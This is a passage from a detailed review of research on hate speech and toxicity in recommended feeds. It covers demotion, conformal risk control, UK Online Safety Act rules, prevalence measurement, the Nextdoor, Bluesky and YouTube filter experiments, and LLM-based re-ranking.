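The claim about engagement rests on Facebook's own research. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed, and none of it isolates hate speech or toxicity. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) used records from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, to compare videos that users had flagged with "Do not recommend" or "Report" against unflagged videos. People watched about the same share of both. This counts against the idea that objectionable videos always hold more attention, but the test is imperfect because a flagged video may be dull rather than close to breaking a rule. Viewing time also leaves out angry replies and shares.

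Kovacs and colleagues compared films with and without each of the ten most common content warnings. For seven of the ten, films with the warning had lower average ratings. Films with blood or gore scored 0.15 lower on a scale from 0.5 to 5, while films with alcohol abuse scored 0.06 higher. In a separate collection of fan fiction, works tagged for pornography received about 35 more likes than other works, and works tagged for death received 40 fewer. Sensitive material is therefore not consistently more or less popular. But ratings and likes measure approval, whereas Zuckerberg claimed that people engage with borderline posts even when they don't approve of them.

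Whether ranking rewards engagement depends on how the platform designs it. In *Evaluating recommender systems*, a study for the UK regulator Ofcom, Howard, Neudert and colleagues (2023) warn against general claims about recommenders because the systems differ so much in what they predict and how they weight those predictions. X's published formula, for example, counts predicted blocks and reports against a post. Such signals can be weak in practice. De Toni and colleagues found that about 8% of the Kuaishou users they studied were shown a video again after flagging it.

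The conclusion follows where both premises hold, but the argument leaves open how strong demotion has to be. Let *x* measure how close a post is to the line, from 0 for a post nowhere near it to 1 for a post that touches it. Suppose engagement is 1 + *x*, so it doubles at the line, and the platform multiplies engagement by 1 − 0.5*x* to get a post's score. A post at the line scores 2 × 0.5 = 1, the same as a post nowhere near it. But a post halfway to the line scores 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125, so authors still gain by being somewhat provocative. If the platform multiplies by 1 − *x* instead, the score is 1 − *x*², which keeps falling as posts get closer to the line.

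Here *x* is how provocative a post is, whereas *p* in the earlier formula is the probability that it violates the rules. One post can clearly fall just inside the rules, while another can have a *p* of 0.5 because the classifier lacks context. A platform that uses *p* in place of *x* will demote some posts merely because they are hard to classify.

Critics can object that demotion enforces a second standard that the platform doesn't publish. Authors can read a removal rule and challenge decisions made under it, but an author whose posts lose half their ranking score may never find out and has no written standard to follow. This objection is strongest when demotion begins abruptly at a threshold, because authors who discover the threshold can stay just below it, as they could with a removal rule. A gradual penalty has no such threshold, but it is even harder to explain to an author because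 every post loses a different amount.

A platform has reason to withhold exact weights, since users could game them, but it can still describe the kinds of posts it demotes. EU law also requires platforms to notify users of many such restrictions on their posts. Zuckerberg later became more concerned about wrongful enforcement. *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that in January 2025 he complained of "too many mistakes and too much censorship". In the threshold rule, this concern means a higher *c*_wrong.

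### Setting a limit on unwanted posts

A platform may find it easier to set a limit on the share of bad posts than to decide how serious each mistake is. Conformal risk control is a statistical method that turns such a limit into a threshold. De Toni and colleagues applied it to video recommendations, counting a video as unwanted if the user had flagged it. Their results therefore cover personal dislike as well as harm, and do not measure hate speech or toxicity.

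The method starts with a trained recommender and a set of past users whose flags the platform already knows. Each item has a score, and the filter keeps items that score at least λ. Raising λ makes the filter stricter. For each possible λ, the platform works out what share of each user's filtered list was unwanted and averages the shares over all *n* users. Call this average R(λ). The platform then picks the lowest λ for which

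*n* / (*n* + 1) × R(λ) + 1 / (*n* + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the chosen limit. The term 1 / (*n* + 1) allows for the worst case, in which everything in the next user's list is unwanted. With a limit of 5% and 99 past users, the average on past data has to be at most about 4.04%. With 999 users, it can be as high as 4.9%.

The expected share of unwanted items for a new user is then at most α, provided that new users resemble past ones and a stricter filter never raises the share. The scores do not have to be calibrated probabilities, but if they are poor, the filter must discard more good items.

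Discarding items can leave a list short or empty. De Toni and colleagues give an example with four videos. The one the user does not want has a relevance score of 5, and the other three have a score of 1. If the filter uses the same relevance score, any threshold high enough to drop the unwanted video also drops the other three. A separate score for the risk that the user will flag a video would avoid this problem. De Toni and colleagues instead fill the gaps with videos the user has already watched and did not flag.

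A test on Kuaishou data from April and May 2022 compared removing unwanted videos with replacing them. It covered 5,657 users, 117,695 videos and lists of 20 recommendations, and used four models to score the videos. Removing videos met every target for reducing unwanted content, and usually removed more than necessary, but ranking quality fell sharply as the targets became stricter. Replacing videos preserved more of the quality. To eliminate unwanted videos completely, the system had to remove or replace the entire list.

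Replacement was not always safe, because people sometimes flagged a video on the second viewing after skipping it on the first. When the researchers allowed any unflagged video as a replacement, the system missed its targets. It met them again once the researchers limited replacements to videos the user had at least partly watched the first time, though stricter requirements left fewer replacements.

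The guarantee covers only what people flag, and 60% of the Kuaishou users who had flagged anything flagged fewer than one video in 1,000. It also applies to the average across users, so a 1% limit is met if 95 users in 100 see nothing unwanted and the other five have feeds that are 20% unwanted. In the test, the users who flagged the most influenced the threshold disproportionately, which made the filter stricter than necessary for everyone else. The researchers suggest setting separate thresholds for people with enough history.

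A platform could apply the same method to hate speech by using reviewers' decisions in place of users' flags. Because hate speech is rare, the limit would have to be very low. A limit of 0.1% requires data from at least 999 past users, and with exactly 999 the filter would have to leave no hateful posts in any of their lists. The guarantee would fail if a new slur or an organised campaign made current posts unlike the past data.

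### UK rules for recommended feeds

In the United Kingdom, the Online Safety Act 2023 limits platforms' freedom to choose between these actions by imposing duties on them. The regulator, Ofcom, publishes codes of practice that recommend ways to meet those duties. A platform that follows all the relevant measures in the codes counts as compliant. According to a UK government memorandum, it may use other measures if it can show that they are equally effective.

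The main rules on recommended feeds protect children. Ofcom's *Protection of Children Code of Practice for user-to-user services* contains three measures on recommender systems:

- Platforms should exclude posts that may be "primary priority content" from children's feeds. This category covers pornography and material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.
- Platforms should exclude posts that may be "priority content" or give them a low degree of prominence. This category includes abuse that targets protected traits and content that incites hatred, so it is the measure that applies to most legal hate speech.
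- Large platforms with several kinds of risk should let children give negative feedback on a post, keep that post out of the child's feed and recommend fewer posts like it.

The first two measures apply to services that children are likely to use and that have at least a medium risk of the content in question. They protect every UK user whom a reliable age check has not confirmed to be an adult, so adults who have not passed one get the same filtered feed as children.

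Ofcom's measures require platforms to act on posts "indicated potentially" to be harmful by the information available to them, but set no numerical threshold. A score from a hate speech classifier that a platform already runs appears to count as available information, though the measures do not require platforms to build one. If moderators review a post and decide that it is not harmful, the platform no longer has to restrict it under these measures. For hate speech, the platform chooses between exclusion and demotion, but has to consider the risks to children of different ages.

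The first version of this code was in force from 4 July 2025 to 2 November 2026, according to Ofcom's *Online safety regulatory documents*. The amendments Ofcom prepared in June 2026 concerned its crisis response measures and kept the three measures on recommender systems.

Further rules on illegal content, which includes some hate speech, such as stirring up racial hatred, are going through Parliament. In June 2025 Ofcom proposed that platforms keep potentially illegal posts out of recommended feeds until moderators find them legal (Smith, 2025, *Ofcom's proactive technology measures*). The news site DIGIT described the proposal as covering users in general. The final decision, in Ofcom's *Statement: Online Safety - Additional Safety Measures* of 16 November 2026, covers children's feeds.

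In *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, online safety minister Ian Murray (2026) says the measure will protect children from suspected illegal content while platforms assess it. Parliament has 40 days to object, and the measure takes effect 21 days after Ofcom issues the amended code. It is therefore not in force in early December 2026 and cannot take effect before January 2027.

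In July 2026, Ofcom published a draft code that would let adults on the largest services exclude certain kinds of legal content from their feeds or cover it with an alert or blur, according to LexBlog's *UK online safety update* (2026). The Act's list of such content includes abuse based on race, religion or sexual orientation, so adults could apply these controls to legal hate speech.

Compliance with the existing rules is uneven. In May 2026 Ofcom said that TikTok and YouTube had failed to explain how they would make their recommended feeds safe for children. At a November hearing for the Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry *The Online Safety Act* (2026), the chair cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the children's duties began. That finding covers all harmful content, so exposure to hate speech could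 still have changed.

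## How exposure is measured and how far filtering reduces it

Exposure is how often people view harmful posts. The number of harmful posts deleted, which platforms often publish, is a poor guide to exposure because one post may reach a million people and another nobody. Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) gives this uneven spread as a reason to count views.

Another common measure is the proactive rate, the share of deleted posts that the platform found before any user reported them. On Facebook it rose from 23.6% to over 97% for hate speech, according to Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021). But the rate excludes hateful posts that nobody found, so a platform that detects and deletes ten hateful posts and misses a million would have a proactive rate of 100%.

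### Prevalence

Prevalence is the share of all content views that are views of harmful posts:

prevalence = views of harmful posts / views of all posts

Meta's *Prevalence* defines a view on Facebook and Instagram as a post appearing on someone's screen. YouTube's equivalent of prevalence is the violative view rate, which Google's *Transparency Report* defines as the share of views that go to videos breaking any of YouTube's rules except those on spam.

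An example with invented numbers shows why timing matters. Suppose 100 hateful posts would each get 900 views if the platform did not remove them, and users view 10 million posts in total. The platform deletes 90 of the 100, and users view other posts instead.

| When the platform deletes the 90 posts | Views of those 90 | Views of the other 10 | Harmful views | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
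| Never | 81,000 | 9,000 | 90,000 | 0.90% |
| After 400 views each | 36,000 | 9,000 | 45,000 | 0.45% |
| Immediately | 0 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 0.09% |

In the middle row, the platform has deleted 90% of the hateful posts and half of the harmful views remain. If *d* is the share of harmful posts that the platform deletes, and *e* is the share of their potential views that those posts collect first, the share of harmful views that remains is

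(1 − *d*) + *d* × *e*.

The share of harmful views that remain is 0.1 + 0.9 × 400/900 = 0.5. If the platform found all 100 posts but still acted after 400 views, 44% would remain. If it still found only 90 but acted after 200 views, 30% would remain. In this example, acting sooner reduces exposure more than finding the last ten posts.

The formula assumes that all harmful posts would get the same number of views. If the ten missed posts would have drawn half of all harmful views, half of those views remain even when the platform deletes the other 90 posts immediately.

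Excluding or demoting posts can also lower prevalence without deleting anything, but only if those posts break the rules. Views of permitted borderline posts do not count as harmful, so reducing them does not change prevalence.

To estimate prevalence, Meta takes a sample of views and has reviewers label the content in each one. The sample includes posts that the classifiers passed, so the estimate covers hate speech that they missed. It has to be large because violations are rare. As an illustration, Meta uses a range of 0.18% to 0.20% for nudity. With a simple random sample, the number of views needed is about

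*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²,

where *p* is the prevalence and *m* is half the width of the range. For *p* = 0.0019 and *m* = 0.0001, this comes to about 730,000 views. Meta reduces the number by sampling more heavily in places where violations are more common. For the rarest violations it publishes only an upper limit. If reviewers checked 7,500 random views and found no violation, for example, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.04%.

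Measured prevalence also depends on the reviewers. On Instagram, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to changes in how the company trains reviewers and organises their work. Meta also plans to use AI to help measure prevalence in later reports. If that AI makes the same mistakes as the classifiers that enforce the rules, the estimate will leave out some of what they miss. Prevalence also counts only what the current rules forbid, so a platform that starts to allow a certain insult can report lower prevalence while its users see the same posts.

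### Averages, test accounts and shared blind spots

If each user views 200 posts a day and the prevalence of hate speech is 0.1%, users see an average of one hateful post every five days. The average would be the same if 2% of users saw ten hateful posts every day and the other 98% saw none. A filter could halve prevalence by reducing exposure among people who rarely saw hate speech, while barely changing what the most exposed users see. To detect this, researchers need data on how exposure is distributed across users, such as the share who see more than five hateful posts a day.

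Researchers who cannot get data on real users often create test accounts run by a script. Because the script controls everything an account watches, researchers can compare two accounts that differ in only one respect. This makes test accounts useful for showing what a recommender can do, but much less useful for showing what users typically see, because nobody knows how many real people behave like the script.

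Many studies also use the same classifier to filter posts and to measure the result. Suppose a feed produces 1,000 views of hateful posts, and the classifier flags the posts that account for 600 of those views. If the filter hides every flagged post and the same classifier then scores the feed, it flags nothing, and the study reports a 100% reduction when the true reduction is 60%. The classifier would probably miss the courteous post about keeping Muslim families out of town, so that post would stay in the feed without counting as exposure. It might also flag the report of a slur on the tram, and the study would then count hiding that post as a reduction in hate speech. Human labels on a random sample of views from both groups would reveal such errors. User reports can also help, but they are rarer and reflect what people choose to report.

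### Two trials on Nextdoor

The most direct evidence about filtering comes from Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods where members join with their real names and home addresses. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) describes two randomised trials with live users, each comparing 50,000 members who had a filter with 50,000 who did not.

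The 2022 trial covered comments under posts in the United States. The filter hid a comment only if at least one member had reported it as hurtful or harmful and a Nextdoor model gave it a high enough score. The model estimated whether the community's moderators would vote to remove the comment. Members entered the trial when they opened a thread that contained such a comment. They could switch to a view of all comments, but did so in under 1% of cases where the option appeared.

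In the second trial, which began on 28 November 2023, Nextdoor used Perspective to score posts and comments for toxicity almost immediately after publication. The filter hid posts and comments that scored 0.70 or higher from the newsfeed, stopped notifications about those posts, and hid those comments by default when a member expanded a thread. The trial covered members in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia who used Nextdoor in English.

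| Trial and measure | Views per user, no filter | Views per user, with filter | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, offensive comments | 2.354 | 2.070 | 12% |
| 2023, offensive posts | 0.085 | 0.004 | 95% |
| 2023, offensive comments | 0.237 | 0.071 | 70% |

The 2022 trial counted a comment as "offensive" if a member had reported it as hurtful or harmful, while the 2023 trial used a high toxicity score. Neither measure separates hate speech from other offensive comments.

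The reduction was only 12% partly because the filter acted late. A comment had to be reported before the filter could hide it, and by then many people had usually read it. Nextdoor hid 98% of the filtered comments within a week of publication, but a thread can get most of its readers much sooner. The measure also counted every reported comment, including those the model scored too low to hide, so even an instant filter would not have achieved a 100% reduction.

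Scoring at creation removed the delay. But the 95% figure applies only to posts. Views of offensive comments, which members saw more often than offensive posts, fell by 70%. Views of offensive posts and comments together fell by 77%, from 0.322 to 0.075 per user. Grüning and Katsaros do not explain why the filter worked less well on comments. Members could still choose to see all comments, but so few did in 2022 that this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

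The 2023 figures also miss any abuse that Perspective failed to detect, because Perspective both chose the posts to hide and counted the offensive views. The number of viewed posts that members reported, the one measure in the trial that did not depend on Perspective, did not fall significantly (*p* = 0.909). But members reported an average of only 0.003 posts each in the filtered group and 0.007 in the control group, so even a large drop would have been hard to detect. The trial therefore shows that Nextdoor could hide nearly all the posts that Perspective scored as toxic, but not how much less abuse members saw by their own judgement.

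Even without the filter, toxic posts were rare on Nextdoor, making up about one post view in 1,750 (a prevalence of 0.057%). Toxic comments made up about one comment view in 410. Exposure was also uneven. In a subsample of 40,000 members, 37,172 had seen nothing offensive in the 30 days before the trial, but most of them had not visited Nextdoor at all. Among the 12,458 who had visited, about 23% had seen at least one offensive post or comment.

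### What the Nextdoor trials can rule out

Neither trial found a significant change in how often members visited, how many posts, comments and advertisements they viewed, or how much they posted, commented and reacted. Members did not write fewer offensive posts or comments either. The results were similar over longer periods, and among frequent visitors, among people who posted and among people who had seen offensive material before.

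The one exception was the average toxicity of the comments that members viewed in 2023, which fell by 4.8% with the filter and 2.6% without it (*p* = 0.005). Some drop is expected when a filter hides the most toxic comments. However, if the filter had no effect on any of the 13 outcomes and the tests were independent, at least one result this strong would still occur by chance about 6% of the time.

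A result that is not statistically significant can still be compatible with a sizeable effect. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how large an effect the 2023 trial could have missed. Its analysis compared the change in the filtered group with the change in the control group:

effect = (filtered after − filtered before) − (control after − control before)

For visits per user, this is (11.994 − 11.899) − (12.226 − 12.044) = −0.087. Dividing the size of the effect by the square root of the published *F* statistic, 0.57, gives a standard error of 0.115. The 95% range is then −0.31 to +0.14 visits, or about −2.6% to +1.1%. The same calculation for other outcomes gives these ranges:

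| Outcome per user | Control, after | Filtered, after | Approximate 95% range for the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 12.2 | 12.0 | −2.6% to +1.1% |
| Comments viewed | 97.6 | 93.5 | −3.8% to +1.3% |
| Advertisements viewed | 40.0 | 37.8 | −11% to +1.5% |
| Comments written | 0.47 | 0.35 | −10% to +6% |
| Posts written | 0.091 | 0.109 | −10% to +38% |

The two groups already wrote different numbers of comments before the trial, so the filter did not cause the gap between 0.47 and 0.35.

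The null result for visits is fairly precise. The result for advertisements is less precise and cannot rule out a loss of 11%, which would matter a great deal to a platform that depends on advertising. The amount of writing varies so much between members that the trial could have missed a large change in it. This problem is worse for offensive comments. Members wrote only about 0.002 of them each, so the trial could easily have missed a drop of a third.

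Grüning and Katsaros argue that the second trial answers the main objection to the first. If behaviour didn't change in 2022 because a 12% reduction was too weak, it should have changed when the reduction reached 95%. But the two percentages have very different baselines. The 2022 filter prevented about 0.28 offensive views per user (2.354 − 2.070), while the 2023 filter prevented about 0.25, counting posts and comments together. This comparison assumes that both sets of averages are totals for the trial period, as the number of visits suggests, and ignores the different definitions of "offensive". On these figures, the 2023 filter removed a larger share of offensive views, but no more of them per user than the 2022 filter did. A similar filter on a platform with far more abuse could have a different effect on behaviour.

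The researchers also ran Bayesian tests, but these add little support for the null results. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit two hypotheses, here that the filter had an effect and that it had none. A value of 0.1 means that the data fit "no effect" ten times better. Most of the behavioural outcomes in the 2023 trial had values between 0.07 and 0.13, but to save computation, the researchers ran the tests on random subsamples of only 1,000 members. Views of offensive comments had a value of 0.099, which favours "no effect", although the full data clearly show that the filter cut them by 70%. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%, but their value was 1.5, which is inconclusive. Because the tests missed these large effects, they cannot show that smaller ones are absent.

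Nextdoor built the filters and supplied the data. The two researchers controlled the analysis and the decision to publish, and received no personal payment or equity from the company.

### A redesigned feed on Bluesky

The Nextdoor filters left the ranking system as it was and hid individual posts. An experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, changed the ranking itself. William Brady of Northwestern University led the experiment, whose results appeared in *Nature* in 2026. As Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes, the researchers recruited 2,000 active users in the United States who identified as Democrats or Republicans. For eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, each person used one of three feeds, chosen at random:

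- an engagement feed, which favoured posts likely to attract reactions, as on X and Facebook
- a chronological feed, which put the newest posts first and served as the control
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which reduced the influence of the most extreme users

Before the election, the engagement feed showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed. After the election, it showed nearly 80% more. Switching from engagement ranking to chronological order would therefore have cut this content by about 27% before the election and 44% after it, without any classifier. These figures do not measure hate speech, and most political posts are not toxic.

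The redesigned feed showed people less toxic content than the engagement feed did, but neither the university's account nor Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), an article from its business school, gives the size of the reduction. The researchers classified about 6% of posts on Bluesky as toxic, so a feed had much more to reduce there than on Nextdoor.

The two sources also differ on how the redesigned feed worked. According to Northwestern University, it ranked very frequent posters lower, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive ones more likely. According to Kellogg Insight, it did not assess content and only reduced the reach of accounts that engagement ranking usually amplifies. If Northwestern's description is right, toxicity scores helped reduce toxicity. Kellogg Insight's description would mean that a platform can reduce toxicity without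 scoring posts for it, because a small number of accounts write a large share of the toxic ones. However, limiting whole accounts also hides their harmless posts.

After the election, people with the redesigned feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed. The engagement feed made users think their network was more hostile to the other party, but it did not significantly change what they posted, liked or shared. Very few participants engaged with toxic posts. Users of the engagement feed also misjudged how acceptable others found toxic posts, though the two accounts of the experiment disagree on whether they overestimated or underestimated it. Bluesky's users lean left and the experiment covered two months around an election, so the effects may differ in size on other platforms.

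### Filters on the user's side

Nextdoor's staff could change the feed directly, and Bluesky lets outsiders build their own feeds. On most platforms, though, researchers can only alter what reaches the user's screen, usually with software in the browser. *User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds* (Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak, 2026) examines whether such a filter also changes what YouTube later recommends, using automated accounts on the live site rather than human participants.

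Each account first watched about 100 videos for 30 seconds each. Depending on the condition, none, a quarter or half of these videos were harmful, meaning they contained physical harm, sexual harm, or hate and harassment. In each of the 30 rounds that followed, YouTube supplied recommendations, a classifier scored their titles and descriptions, and a filter changed the list. One version of the filter moved the videos with the highest scores to the bottom. The other replaced every video that scored at least 0.8 with a random harmless one. The account then picked a video to watch, with each position in the list 0.9 times as likely to be chosen as the one above it. Three viewing histories, two parts of the site and three treatments (the two filters and no filter) made 18 conditions of 1,000 accounts each.

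The outcome was the share of harmful videos in YouTube's own list, before the filter changed it. After 30 rounds, that share on the homepage was 8.48% without a filter, 8.13% with replacement and 7.00% with downranking. Downranking reduced the share by about 17% relative to no filter by changing what the accounts watched. This measure excludes the filter's immediate effect on what appeared on the screen. With replacement, for instance, the altered list contained no flagged videos.

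Downranking also helped accounts that had never watched a harmful video in training. Without a filter, the harmful share of their homepage recommendations rose by 2.5 percentage points over the 30 rounds, compared with 0.8 points with downranking. Li and colleagues suggest that replacement may have helped less because the random substitutes made it harder for YouTube to infer the account's interests. In the list of videos to watch next, the harmful share fell to 0.93% over the 30 rounds even without a filter, which left little for either method to reduce.

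The study offers little support for using such filters against hate speech in particular. Neither method had a statistically significant effect on hate and harassment alone, and most of the overall decline came from videos of physical harm.

The study used the same classifier to filter videos and to measure exposure. In a test on 560 videos, the classifier wrongly flagged 22 of the 280 harmless ones, or 7.9%. At that rate, a homepage with no harmful videos would appear to be 7.9% harmful, which is close to the 8.48% that the study found. The false alarm rate cannot be that high everywhere, because after 30 rounds the classifier flagged under 1% of the videos to watch next. Still, false alarms make the absolute percentages hard to trust. The comparison between treatments is more reliable, since false alarms affect all of them.

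### Simulated feeds

Some earlier work did without a live platform altogether. Coupette, Neumann and Gionis (2023), in *Reducing Exposure to Harmful Content via Graph Rewiring*, treated recorded YouTube recommendations as a network in which each video links to the videos that YouTube suggests next. A simulated user follows links at random and has a fixed chance α of stopping after each video. If α is 0.05, the user watches 20 videos on average. Each video has a harm value *c* between 0 and 1. The expected harm from all possible starting points is

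total exposure = **1**ᵀ(**I** − **P**)⁻¹**c**,

where **P** holds the probabilities of moving from one video to another, **I** is the identity matrix and **1** is a column of ones. The inverse matrix counts how often a user who starts at one video can expect to reach each of the others.

The method reduces this total by replacing one recommended link at a time. Replacing a link helps most when many users reach the page it is on and the old target leads to much more harm than the new one. Suppose 200 users follow a link to a video and then watch an average of three harmful videos each. If the new link reduces that average to 0.5, the change prevents about 500 harmful views.

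On the YouTube data, replacing 100 of several hundred thousand links halved the modelled exposure, and the new recommendations were at most 5% less relevant than the old ones. The harm values came from labels for how radical each channel was, not from measures of hate speech or toxicity. On news articles, each replacement had a much smaller effect. The model also gives everyone the same recommendations, whereas a personalised feed has no fixed set of links to replace. The idea that a few heavily used recommendations can account for much of the exposure still applies.

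Later simulations used language models to reorder a feed. *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content* (Oak, Haroon and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that shows the model two posts at a time and asks which is more harmful, allowing "none" as an answer. A post gains a point each time the model picks it, and the system puts the posts with the fewest points first. The researchers tried asking the question alone, with a definition of harm, or with examples.

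The tests used lists of 20 posts drawn at random from labelled collections, without users or real feeds. The table shows the average position of the first harmful post when six of the 20 are harmful. A perfect order would put it fifteenth, after the 14 harmless posts. The language model is GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is old by 2026 standards, and its results are from whichever of the three prompts worked best.

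| Test material | Original order | Perspective | OpenAI's moderation service | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube videos, six kinds of harm | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| Comments labelled for toxicity | 3.2 | 13.4 | 10.0 | 8.7 |
| Posts labelled for hate speech | 3.1 | 13.1 | 13.6 | 13.9 |

The language model had a clear advantage only on the YouTube videos, where harm included clickbait, gambling promotion and misinformation. Perspective and OpenAI's service were not built to detect most of these. Even on those videos, the first harmful video moved down by only two or three places. Perspective did best on toxicity, though Oak and colleagues suspect Jigsaw had trained it on the same comments.

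On hate speech, the two ordinary classifiers did almost as well as the language model. All three ranked the posts almost perfectly, which suggests that the test was easy. Perspective often misses hate that depends on background knowledge, so it probably did well here because most hateful posts in the collection are openly abusive. A platform that mainly wants to rank such posts lower would gain little from using the more expensive language model.

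The method needs 380 questions for a list of 20 posts, because the posts form 190 pairs and the language model compares each pair in both orders. The 1,500 candidates that Twitter ranked for each request in 2023 would form more than a million pairs, so a platform could apply the method only to the top of a feed that it had already ranked. Most of the questions would also be wasted, because harmful posts are much rarer in many real feeds than in the test. At Nextdoor's rate of toxic posts, only about one in 87 lists of 20 would contain a post to move, so the method would need about 33,000 questions to find each such list. A platform could avoid most of these questions by running a lightweight classifier first and sending the language model only the lists that contain a suspicious post, but posts that the classifier misses would then not reach the language model.

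## How users respond when toxic posts are hidden

Hiding toxic posts had mixed effects on users in two experiments. In one, users wrote posts that were less toxic but spent less time on the filtered platforms. In the other, users' mental health got worse. Platforms often justify filters partly by their effects on users. Grüning and Katsaros recount that when Instagram launched automatic comment filtering, its founder said toxic comments discourage people from enjoying the platform and expressing themselves freely. If that is right, people who see fewer toxic posts should feel better, stay longer and perhaps write more kindly, but the two experiments support only the last of these predictions.

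Most of these results concern toxicity. The exceptions are a survey experiment that tested a hateful post separately and a study of threats and incitement to violence in Facebook comments.

### Less time and fewer advertisements

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested a browser filter on users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. In July 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements aimed at English-speaking adults in the United States using desktop computers. Everyone installed a browser extension presented as a way to improve their experience of social media. Neither the advertisements nor the instructions mentioned toxicity.

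In one experiment, a browser extension only recorded what participants saw and did for the first two weeks. For the next six weeks, it hid toxic posts, comments and replies from 391 participants and hid nothing from the other 351. It scored English text with Detoxify and hid anything with a toxicity score above 0.3. On Twitter, half of the toxic items disappeared within about 0.4 seconds of loading, often before the user had scrolled to them. When a post was hidden from the feed, the posts below it moved up to fill the gap.

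The extension hid 6.6% of the text items that the platforms sent to these users, and the average toxicity score of what they saw fell by 73%. The platforms did not seem to change what they sent in response. Before filtering, the items had an average score of 0.064 in the treated group and 0.063 in the control group. But the extension had no effect on phones, where participants did about 40% of their Twitter and Facebook browsing. Allowing for this, it hid an estimated 4.4% of everything these users would have seen on Twitter and 2.8% on Facebook.

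A filter reduces the number of posts users see even if they scroll as much as before. To avoid counting this as a change in behaviour, the researchers measured how many posts and advertisements each platform offered, including those the extension hid. The table shows the average change per user per day.

| Outcome | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of active use | −1.3 (9%) | −0.4, not significant | −0.6 (7%) |
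| Separate visits | −0.5, not significant | −1.4 (24%) | −0.9 (22%) |
| Posts and comments offered | −16.5 (23%) | +0.2, not significant | −1.9, not significant |
| Advertisements offered | −2.3 (27%) | −0.6 (6%), weak evidence | Not measured |

In 2022, advertisers on Facebook paid about $6.72 for a thousand views in the United States. At that price, showing each user 2.3 fewer advertisements a day for six weeks cost Facebook about 65 cents per user, which would be a large sum across millions of people.

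Most of the time that users stopped spending on the filtered platforms went to other platforms. Treated users spent about 2.3 fewer minutes a day on the three filtered platforms combined, and 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 related sites where the extension hid nothing, mainly other social media such as Reddit. A platform that filters more strictly than its competitors may therefore lose users' time to them. On Twitter, participants also posted less from the mobile app, so they had not simply moved to their phones.

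The finding on time spent is less certain than the finding on posts. In the January 2023 draft of the same paper, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2023) reported no change in time spent on Facebook or Twitter in a sample of 836 people. Both versions found that people looked at 23% less content on Facebook. The May 2026 revision again lists a fall in time spent among its main results.

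An overall index of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations in the 2025 version. The fall is significant only at the 10% level once the analysis accounts for how similar each person's behaviour is from one day to the next.

### Curiosity about posts that people dislike

Toxic posts might hold attention because they make people curious. To test this, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a separate online survey with 4,120 adults in the United States. Participants copied out the text of two posts as practice for a possible paid job transcribing 100 more. The first post was the same for everyone. The second came in one of four versions:

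- a statement of hatred for Black people
- the same sentence with "Mondays" in place of the group
- an insult containing a swear word
- the milder sentence "You are very misguided."

Participants could click to see three comments under the post, and they knew this would not earn them anything. The researchers also asked how entertaining the practice posts were and how much money people would want for transcribing 100 similar ones.

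| Outcome | Hateful version compared with "Mondays" | Profane version compared with mild |
|---|---|---|
| Share who opened the comments | 9.4 percentage points higher | 2.8 points higher, not significant |
| Entertainment rating out of 100 | 23.9 compared with 35.2 | 38.9 compared with 33.8 |
| Pay requested for 100 posts | $0.62 higher | $0.03 higher, not significant |

People were more likely to open the comments under the hateful post even though they found it less entertaining. They also wanted more money to read similar posts, although this difference is not significant without the pilot participants. The survey is rare in studying hate speech separately from other toxicity, but it tested only one hateful sentence. The comparison version replaced the target with "Mondays", which also changed the sentence's meaning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of hostility.

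This fits Zuckerberg's claim that people engage with borderline content even when they don't like it. In *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024) explain how a platform can profit from this pattern. Suppose a user dislikes a hostile post but cannot resist reading the quarrel underneath it. The post makes the user's visit less pleasant but longer, and a platform that sells advertising earns more from the longer visit. In their model, harmful posts reduce what people will pay for a subscription, so a subscription platform generally has no incentive to show them unless network effects keep people on the platform because others use it.

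A fall in engagement after filtering is therefore poor evidence of whether users are better or worse off. The researchers surveyed participants in the extension experiment and found no significant change in well-being, but only 384 people answered, too few to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

### Less toxic writing

The extension never hid what participants wrote themselves, but treated users' own posts and comments were less toxic on Facebook and Twitter. On days when they posted something, the average toxicity score of what they wrote was 0.011 lower on Facebook and 0.019 lower on Twitter, reductions of 30% and 25% relative to the average. On YouTube the change was not significant, and there was much less writing to analyse.

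Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues describe toxicity as contagious. People may pick up the tone of what they read and come to see insults as normal, or they may simply have fewer reasons to reply angrily when they see fewer hostile posts. In the survey at the end, treated and control users gave similar toxicity ratings to seven sample posts. This is only weak evidence against a change in standards, because the survey received few answers.

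The effects on writing and engagement were both stronger among users who had seen more toxic content than the median participant before the filter started. If this pattern holds elsewhere, the average user on a platform could change very little while the most exposed users change considerably. The scores do not show whether users also wrote less hate speech.

### Telling authors that they broke the rules

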